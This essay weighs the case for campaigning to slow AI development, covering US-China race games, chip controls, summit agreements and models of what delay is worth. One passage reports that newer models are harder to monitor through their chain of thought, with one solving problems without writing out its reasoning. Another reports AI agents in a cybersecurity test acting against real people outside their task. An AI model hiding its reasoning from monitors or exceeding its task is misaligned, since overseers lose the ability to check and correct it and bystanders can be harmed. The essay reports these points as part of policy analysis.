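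The players may also disagree about the danger. Suppose campaigners convince American leaders that the chance of disaster is 60%, while Chinese leaders think it is 10%. China will build regardless of what the United States does. Building alongside China is worth −7 by the American estimate and passing is worth −10, so the United States builds too. In this game, a campaign that succeeds in only one country stops neither country unless it raises that country's estimate of the chance of disaster above 90%.

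These thresholds look discouraging next to the median estimate among machine learning researchers, which was only 5 to 10%, but they depend on payoffs that Grace says are made up. The games treat human extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and losing to a rival still counts as ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%, and copying the other side is best from there up to 90%. The upper threshold does not change because the games assume that a second project adds no danger to the first. If each project carried its own separate risk, neither side should build when that risk is above about 9%, even if the other did.

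The games are also too simple because they have each player choose only once whether to build. A reader of the essay pointed out that the usual decision is whether to build an AI 1% better than the best existing one. Most of these steps bring something useful, such as better protein predictions, and nobody knows which one will be dangerous. Grace had observed that the world needs no treaty against eating sand, because hardly anyone would benefit from it. Good information would be enough to stop dangerous AI projects in the same way, but only if builders could recognise the dangerous step before taking it.

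Her spreadsheet goes further by letting two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival does no safety work. If the other player does none either, they have a 50% chance of finishing first, which falls to zero if they work only on safety. Working only on safety is still their best choice, because the rival gets half the benefit of that work, and this is worth more than an even chance of finishing first without it.

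That result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival uses. A rival that ignored the research, or whose models were too different for it to apply, would win the race without becoming any safer. The spreadsheet supports Grace's conclusion that it is not obvious whether to go faster or slower, but it doesn't show that slowing down unilaterally is usually right.

### How much China shares the fear

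In late 2026, a modest American slowdown is less risky than it would be in a close race because, as described earlier, China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies too. China does have many developers. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models, though few of them can be near the frontier.

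American policy is also slowing China directly. Under a rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they are for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company has reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes. Even so, the delay would be far longer than any campaigners have caused at an American company.

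Chinese officials have been taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously in public. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, including a call to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety, and that the countries with advanced AI had the greater responsibility to prevent reckless development. China Daily is an English-language state newspaper written largely for foreigners, so its article is weak evidence of what officials tell one another.

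*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence because party officials are its main readers. It published an essay on AI governance in mid-November 2026, and its website, 求是网, returned to the subject in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The website article says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival.

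According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The article on the website also includes a complaint that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Readers who find this unfair are unlikely to welcome a pause that freezes the American lead.

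Chinese companies seem less worried than the journal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that these companies expect AI to match people but do not yet take seriously the possibility that it could far surpass people. If he is right, they would probably put the chance of disaster well below the level at which passing is the better choice in the games.

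### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that they agreed on a formal AI dialogue, with the next session due in November.

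Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, and that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed to some "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend what Xi and President Biden agreed about nuclear weapons in November 2024. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

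None of this slows frontier AI, since a government can keep humans in charge of its missiles while its companies train whatever they like. The incident channel may be more useful than it sounds, because a little suspicion was enough to restart a race in the games. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* feared that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". A channel for reporting accidents could reduce some of the distrust between the two governments, but neither could use it to check what the other was training.

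Grace suggested in 2022 that if China is all that stops America from slowing down, China could simply propose that they slow down together. Xi's offer in Shenzhen was a small step in that direction, while Trump rejected global rules. It was easy for Xi to ask for safety coordination, however, and he didn't offer to limit any Chinese project. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have criticised the idea of a race. *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (Xiao, 2026) argues that no country can control AI alone because all of them depend on the same supply chains and researchers. Another commentary, from CISS, the university's security studies centre, describes officials nodding gravely at a warning about human survival, then returning to fierce competition when the conference ends.

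### Attention that attracts builders

Warnings about AI can also lead a few listeners to conclude that they should build it before someone else does. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with helping DeepMind get funding and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

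The connection is real, though Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic. It is harder to say how much the warnings sped up AI development. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, and might have found the money elsewhere. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction. The warnings quite possibly brought forward the first large AGI companies by a few years, and they almost certainly influenced who ran them.

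By 2023, investors did not need an open letter warning about AI to learn that it was valuable. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, and Microsoft had promised OpenAI billions of dollars. Another warning would therefore probably do little to make AI more attractive to companies.

Governments differ from Thiel because alarm campaigns are aimed largely at them and they can spend far more than he could. One supporter of a pause gave roughly even odds that campaigning for it does more good than harm, because some governments would hear that AI is dangerous and others that it is powerful. Another replied that companies already had enough money and talent to end the world, and that governments might slow AI development by competing with them for engineers and chips. The first answered that attention to AI could still grow and make things worse.

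The most worrying precedent is the atomic bomb. In 1939, Szilard and other physicists feared that Germany would build one, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The warning helped start the American programme that produced the bomb, while the German programme never came close. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

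But governments can also learn that AI is powerful without campaigners. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, before a huge Chinese television and online audience. In July 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Demonstrations like AlphaGo's win are probably more persuasive to a ministry than essays about extinction, and AI companies produce new ones every few weeks.

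The content of a warning probably matters too. A warning that AI will give its owner enormous power makes building it more attractive, while a warning that nobody could control it has the opposite effect. Campaigners can't separate the two messages entirely, because a machine has to be powerful to be dangerous, but they can avoid describing AI as a weapon that America must get first. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) similarly recommends taking Anthropic's warnings seriously without using them as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

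### Which kinds of pressure reach the dangerous projects

Grace thought that slowing a broad field does not require understanding it, since clumsy regulation tends to slow many things at random. This is a fair answer to people who doubt that regulators could slow AI at all, but delaying dangerous projects in particular requires more than random slowing.

A local ban on data centres affects any company that wants to build there, whatever it plans to use the computers for. General stigma has the most effect on people who care what others think of them. An engineer at Anthropic probably has more friends who disapprove of the work than an engineer in a military laboratory, in America or in China. Stigma also leads to rules against whatever made people angry. Somebody who objects to AI because of privacy, and thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense, has no reason to care whether a company spends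 $10 million or $10 billion on training.

A capability threshold is much better targeted, because it applies to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as give expert help with a biological weapon or take over a company's AI research. It would deal with Shah's worry, since a company couldn't escape it by calling its model a tool. But developers can't fully test a model until they have trained it, and by then it may already have the dangerous capability. Regulators can check computing power in advance, but limits based on it can miss efficient models, as Kaplan's figures for Claude suggest. A threshold in American law also wouldn't delay a model trained in China.

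Export controls on chips slow cautious Chinese companies as much as reckless ones, and they don't restrict American developers. Combined with American limits, they could keep Chinese companies from catching up while American developers slow down. But they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Washington's new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new controls as one of the threats to relations between the two countries.

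Secrecy can be more selective than public concern in which projects it delays. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got a worse result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. AI companies could also keep their best methods secret, though this is harder when thousands of employees know them and customers can study the finished model.

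An international agreement with capability thresholds would target dangerous projects in both countries, but each government would need a way to check the other's compliance. Each could easily see the other's large data centres, but not its improvements in algorithms. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* recommends "building the brakes", which means preparing to restrain AI in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Governments could start by agreeing on tests and counting chips, without yet stopping any projects. The September and November summits produced no announced limit on capabilities or way to verify one.

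## What delay is worth without a technical solution

If a campaign delays every dangerous project by two years and nobody learns how to make the AI safe in that time, the same unsafe AI arrives two years later. This is the futility argument, one of the objections that Grace set out to answer in 2022. Yudkowsky argued similarly that year that if the leading developers all held back, it "just delays this time limit", because the necessary chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expected that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five more would be able to do so.

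The argument needs all of these claims:

- AI much more capable than people will kill everyone unless somebody finds a technical solution first.
- Nobody will find one in the time gained.
- The delay will end.
- The extra time has little value in itself.

Extra time is valuable even if AI eventually kills everyone, just as a treatment can be worthwhile for a patient who will later die of something else. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so if AI would otherwise have killed them all, a year's delay gives them about 8.2 billion more years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, so a year's delay is worth as much as saving about 205 million people. Even six and a half weeks, which a one-fifth cut in computing power might gain, would be worth as much as saving about 25 million.

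The claim that AI will kill everyone without a technical solution is much stronger than most AI researchers believe, since their median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%. If the risk is well below certainty, developers can lower it with precautions that don't fully solve the problem, and extra time helps them do so. But delay also does more harm if the risk is low, because the AI would probably have done a lot of good.

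### The chance of finding a solution

Suppose researchers have the same chance h of finding a solution each year, however long they have been looking. In a very short period dt they fail with probability 1 − h·dt. Multiplying these probabilities over a delay of D years gives a chance of e^(−hD) that they fail throughout, so the chance that they succeed is

1 − e^(−hD).

If h is 5% and the delay is two years, this is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

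| Yearly chance of a solution | 6.5 weeks | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 18% | 33% | 86% |

Nobody knows what h is. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least thirty years. If thirty years is the average wait and success could come at any moment, h is one in thirty and a two-year delay gives a 6.4% chance of success. If the work always takes the full thirty years, a two-year delay gives no chance.

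Alignment may also need several discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose it needs three, and each takes six years and eight months on average. The average total is twenty years, as it is when h is 5%, but the chance of making all three discoveries in the first two years is only 0.4%. The chance of finishing within two years should be higher now, because people have already been working on alignment for about two decades. After ten years without a solution, researchers would probably have made some of the discoveries, and they would have a 9.7% chance of making the rest in the next two years.

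Researchers might also have found a solution without the delay. If the dangerous AI was ten years away and h is 5%, they would have had a 39% chance without it, and two more years add 5.8 percentage points instead of 9.5. If the AI was only one year away, two more years add about nine points. A solution helps only if the developers use it. If there is an even chance that they will, the benefit halves.

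A campaign could also raise h. Bostrom suggests that even an unsuccessful call for a pause might lead to more funding for safety research, since governments may find funding easier to accept than a pause.

### Whether safety research needs better models

Delay also makes safety researchers wait longer for the next generation of models, which they may need. Grace thought it plausible that safety work is more effective on more advanced AI, but knew of no decisive analysis either way.

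Bostrom builds this idea into a model. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Once developers have an AGI but have not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the real system and get its help, and he expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months. Progress stays fast for about another year, slows to its earlier pace for several years, and eventually becomes very slow. If this is right, a month just after AGI exists is worth much more to safety researchers than a month now. But Bostrom assumed these rates, so the model can't be used to determine whether there will be a windfall.

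Recent evidence suggests that better models also make some safety work harder. Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

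The same thing is happening at the companies. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More capable models are therefore more like the one that might be dangerous, but researchers find it harder to see what they are doing.

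Lindsey works on interpretability, which means looking inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on understanding this process completely. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't state. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

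This is evidence both for and against delay. Anthropic's team changed direction partly because of behaviour in recent models that nobody could have studied in older ones. But the team also has a growing number of incidents to investigate, which leaves less time for long projects. A year without a more capable model would probably let some researchers return to those projects, and they would be unlikely to run out of unexplained behaviour to study in the models they already have.

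Old models can also be informative. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes many months of work at the company Goodfire on neurons, the small units that make up a network. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, which would make them very hard to understand. Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. With some ordinary design changes, and the same model size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

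Safety researchers got this result by spending time on a model far from the frontier. But capabilities research also helped, since engineers had made the design changes to help networks learn better. Interpreting neurons is also a long way from making a model pursue the right aims. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that safety researchers need the next model to make much progress.

### Security, evaluation and agreements

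Some precautions take months of ordinary work rather than a breakthrough. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident, which it reported in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests live, and reconsidered their design. By 1 October, AISI was ready to resume most of the paused work.

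Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a longer project. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good as all the outsiders it rewards for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had only moderate confidence of doing this by January 2027. It finished on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting the goal, by building an automated system. Anthropic judged its own success, and it kept releasing new models during the work. A delay would help by allowing such a safeguard to be ready before the model that needs it.

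Neither project would help much against an AI that was far more capable than people and tried to escape. But they could prevent smaller disasters, and better security would make it harder for a careless group to steal a model and run it without safeguards.

Governments could also use the time to pass laws and prepare international agreements. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might temporarily suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. The two countries would first have to agree on who could inspect which buildings. A year of such preparation might lower the risk very little by itself, but it could make a longer pause possible.

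A short delay may therefore lead to a longer one. If each year of delay has a 40% chance of leading to another, the delay lasts 1/(1 − 0.4) years on average, or 20 months. Grace points out that people changed their minds very quickly in February 2020, as Covid spread. She also notes that a year of delay gives eight billion people a year each, so only a tiny share of them have to use it well. Very few of them, though, would know how to work on AI safety or be in a position to negotiate a treaty.

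### Why MIRI turned to advocating a halt

MIRI began advocating a halt after losing most of its hope in technical research. By December 2020 it had judged that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. Three years later it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

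Meanwhile, politics had begun to look a little more hopeful. Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to end in disaster. MIRI still thought its policy work would probably fail, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

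MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand the problem much better, with no fixed end date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying a brain into a computer, and have the enhanced people work on it. To keep the time limit from running out, Yudkowsky also called in *Time* for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, which governments would lower as algorithms improved.

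MIRI agrees with the futility argument that a solution is unlikely to come soon, but not that the delay must end soon. Its plan depends on copying a human brain, which is probably much further away than AGI, so it makes sense only if a halt can last for decades. A two-year pause would be almost useless. MIRI also has a more modest aim, an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down dangerous projects if governments later decide to. A few years might be enough to build that.

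One MIRI staff member disagreed with its priorities and wanted it to keep focusing substantially on research, especially technical work that could support safety standards. If researchers give up alignment work to campaign, they make a solution less likely in each year of delay that the campaign gains. This loss was probably small for MIRI, because it expected little from its own research, but it could be much larger for an organisation whose research was going well.

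### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like dangerous heart surgery than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation may die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If AI would have prevented all these deaths, a year's delay would lose as many lives, on average, as a 0.73% risk of AI killing everyone. To break even for people now alive, each year of delay must therefore cut that risk by about 0.7 percentage points, and a delay of six and a half weeks must cut it by about 0.09 points.

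People who die during the delay lose their chance of a longer life only if the AI would have worked. If it would have killed everyone with probability p, the break-even is 0.73 × (1 − p) percentage points a year, which is 0.66 points when p is 10% and 0.37 when p is 50%. If p is 100%, as in the futility argument, the AI wouldn't have saved anybody, so the delay causes no deaths.

This can be combined with the yearly chance of finding a solution. Suppose a solution would remove the risk completely. At the start of a delay, the search for one lowers the risk at a rate of p × h per year, so some delay is worthwhile when

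p × h > 0.0073 × (1 − p), or p > 0.0073 / (0.0073 + h).

If the chance of a solution each year (h) is 1%, delay is worthwhile only if the risk without a solution is above 42%. That threshold falls to 13% if h is 5%, and to 3.5% if h is 20%. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% would need to expect a 7% chance of a solution each year, and one who puts it at 5% would need to expect a 14% chance. Some other precaution that lowered the risk just as fast would also be enough.

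A thirty-year halt is much harder to justify if only people now alive count, because about two billion of them would die in that time. Somebody who thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone would still accept the halt. But for somebody who puts the risk at 10%, even eliminating it would save only 820 million lives on average, far fewer than would be lost during the halt if AI could have prevented those two billion deaths.

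Assuming that AI would prevent all deaths probably overstates what people lose by waiting. If AI prevented only half, a year's delay would break even with half the reduction in risk. People would also lose less by waiting if existing models could help a lot with ageing and disease, which Grace thinks plausible. The break-even depends even more on age. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year, compared with around 5% for an 80-year-old in a rich country. If each of them cared only about living to see a safe AI, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about seventy times as much to be worthwhile for the 80-year-old.

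The break-even counts lives without asking how long they would be. Bostrom also looks at their length. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would live about 1,400 more years. Comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all, he finds that AI increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The 97% result sounds absurd as a policy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it as one. It follows from treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, whereas most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

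His next model allows for waiting. The risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety improves. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The launch date that gives people the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the net value of delay is negative, people should launch the AI at once. If the risk from launching starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months, using Bostrom's death rates.

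That answer depends heavily on Bostrom's value for m₀, which is 2.5% a year. He chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, but it also implies that about 200 million people die in the first year. That is more than three times the actual number, because most people now alive are fairly young and won't die for decades. With the actual rate of about 0.75%, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years. A rate of 1%, which allows for people getting older during the wait, gives between eight and nine years. So the model greatly overstates the harm of short delays, and with a more realistic death rate, it favors waiting for years in cases where Bostrom would wait for months.

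In his model, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before usually makes the best launch date later, unless AI would also make life much better. Allowing for people's dislike of gambling with their lives also makes it later. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes it earlier, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long. When he adds the safety windfall, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

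Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Even if he and Bostrom both cared only about people now alive and wanted them to live as long as possible, they could still disagree about delay, because they disagree about the risk and how fast it is falling.

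### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. If people could one day settle other galaxies, extinction would prevent all of those future lives, while a delay of a few years would prevent only a minute fraction of them, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, even though every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives.

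If future generations count and humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a year of delay gives up a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one part in a billion. If only people now alive count, the same year has to cut the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points, a threshold several million times higher.

Bostrom already knew in 2014 that the value of delay depends on which people one counts. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, notes that counting only present people favours speed, because advanced technology might save them. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves out future generations. According to a note at the start of the forum version, he had planned to include them but set the subject aside for later work, "which might never get done". The note also recommends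 not fixating on the specific numbers.

Waiting ten million years is unrealistic because something other than AI could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these background dangers with the danger of launching AI. In the model, humanity should wait as long as safety is improving proportionally faster than the background danger builds up. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a war or an engineered disease will cause extinction, and that a safe AI would prevent it. To be worthwhile, a year of delay then has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. This is much more than a billionth but only a seventh of the break-even for people now alive. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and thought that people who cared only about their own survival should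 accept even more.

A delay might also become permanent, which would be nearly as bad as extinction for someone who thinks most of the value of the future depends on advanced AI. If there is a 1% chance of this, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about a percentage point to be worthwhile. Bostrom describes how this could happen unintentionally. Whoever controls the launch might intend to go ahead eventually but keep preferring to wait a little longer while they are young and healthy. By the time they grow old, others with the same preference may have replaced them.

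Grace finds the idea that AI research would never restart so wild that she suspects she is missing part of the reasoning. Gene splicing and genetically modified crops mostly support her, since neither stopped everywhere for good. But Bostrom worries most about a strictly enforced worldwide ban, which would leave nowhere for the research to continue. MIRI wants such a ban because a weaker one might not last long enough, so the global reach and strict enforcement that would make the halt effective would also make it harder to end.

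## The goodwill of AI researchers and companies

If an academic discovered how to make a very capable AI safe, the discovery would prevent no harm until the company building that AI used it. The company might refuse because the method was slow or expensive, or because its staff disliked the people recommending it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Outside researchers also need companies to let them study the newest models and tell them about failures.

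The earlier model of the search for a solution gives a rough estimate of how much lost goodwill would cancel the benefit of a delay. With a 5% chance of a solution each year and the dangerous AI ten years away, a two-year delay raises the chance of finding one in time from 39.3% to 45.1%. The campaign therefore does more harm than good if it lowers the chance that developers use the solution by more than about 13% (1 − 39.3/45.1), for example from 50% to below 44%. The table gives the break-even point for other delays.

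| Dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in | 6.5-week delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 1 year | 11% | 49% | 65% |

A campaign that gains only a few weeks, long before the danger arrives, is worthwhile only if it doesn't annoy developers at all. If the danger is a year away and the delay is long, the campaign can lose half of developers' willingness to help and still do more good than harm. The model leaves out other things developers provide, such as letting outsiders study their AI models. If developers stopped allowing that too, the yearly chance of a solution would fall, and the campaign would have to preserve more of their goodwill to be worthwhile.

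### The fear of making enemies

Steven Byrnes and Scott Alexander feared that pushing for slower AI would turn AI researchers against safety people. Grace also cites Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top AI companies.

One opponent of campaigning pointed out that AI researchers were much more powerful than the people worried about them. Many researchers thought AI safety was silly but didn't bother to oppose it, while others thought it was important and kept working on AI anyway. A campaign to slow their research might give the first group a reason to fight back, and it might lose the second group's sympathy.

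Another opponent argued that if slower AI is only 60% likely to be better, and being wrong does as much harm as being right does good, the expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4, or a fifth of what it would be if slower AI were certain to be better. The opponent added that AI research was vastly bigger than safety research, so the same effort would make a greater difference to safety. Somebody replied that size could favour slowing AI, because taking 1% from a $10 billion field removes $100 million, while expanding a $1 million field tenfold adds only $9 million. This reply leaves out diminishing returns. The first few million dollars in a neglected field pay for the most obviously useful work, and the last 1% of spending in a huge field probably pays for much less. But this argument for leaving AI researchers alone is weaker now that the leading companies have safety teams than it was when hardly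 anyone did safety research.

Andrew Critch, who has worked on extinction risks for more than a decade, describes a loss of goodwill in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He used to find Yann LeCun, the founder of Facebook's AI laboratory, thoughtful and reasonable about AI. Between roughly 2015 and 2020, he writes, numerous safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun in public and in private. Critch thinks LeCun's public opinions on the risk have since become much worse, and he largely blames LeCun's opponents.

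LeCun might have dismissed the risk anyway, because he also doubts on technical grounds that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Rudeness is also different from asking for delay. Critch himself signed the 2023 pause letter and advocated for it while remaining a fan of OpenAI, though he feared that other companies were learning from the heavy criticism of OpenAI to be less open about the dangers.

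Readers replied that OpenAI deserved more criticism than Critch allowed. One noted that OpenAI had chosen to work with Microsoft, whose conduct Critch considered reckless. Another guessed that OpenAI had taken three to seven years away from alignment work, and thought most companies would have released ChatGPT to the public simply because it was a good product. Preserving goodwill has a drawback if it requires keeping quiet about decisions like these.

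### Do researchers share the worry?

Grace gave several answers to the fear that pushing for caution would make enemies. She first argued that it is a way of cooperating with AI researchers, because they don't want to destroy the world and many already consider AI a serious danger. About half of the researchers in the survey she used were more pessimistic than she was.

A later and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), supports only part of this. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. About 70% wanted society to give more priority to research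 on reducing the risks.

They disagreed much more about speed. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed, and 38% chose faster progress. So researchers who agree that AI might cause a catastrophe may still resent an attempt to slow it down. About a third of the field would have supported a campaign for delay, while most would have supported a campaign for more safety research.

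Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. The survey also came before AI agents began to cause real incidents, and opinion could easily have changed since. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of just over 1,000 American AI experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, which suggests that regulation is less divisive than slowing AI down.

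### Is asking for caution a betrayal?

Grace also objected to the word "defecting". She argued that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to be careful doesn't betray them. She also thought it made little sense to call it cooperation when safety people keep quiet about what they want while capabilities researchers keep building. She preferred to describe safety people's fear as "we might get punished".

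I find no flaw in that as ethics, but it doesn't lower the price.

A researcher who wrongly feels betrayed can still refuse to help. Grace accepted that the people in charge of AI might respond badly, and she was arguing about who should take the blame.

She also had a practical reason for caring about the word. Someone who describes every evening with friends as cheating on their partner will eventually upset the partner, even though the evenings are harmless. Similarly, safety people who describe slowing AI as a betrayal may teach AI researchers to see it as one. This seems right, but it probably matters less than how many researchers want AI to go faster.

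Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests that harsh accusations do not always reduce goodwill. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying publicly agreed. But Coxon was a colleague, and an outsider who said the same thing might have been received less warmly.

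### Can somebody else campaign?

Grace also argued that even if campaigning did ruin relations between safety people and AI researchers, many other people have a stake in what happens and could campaign instead. It irritated her when people discussed what "we" should do as if only the safety community could act.

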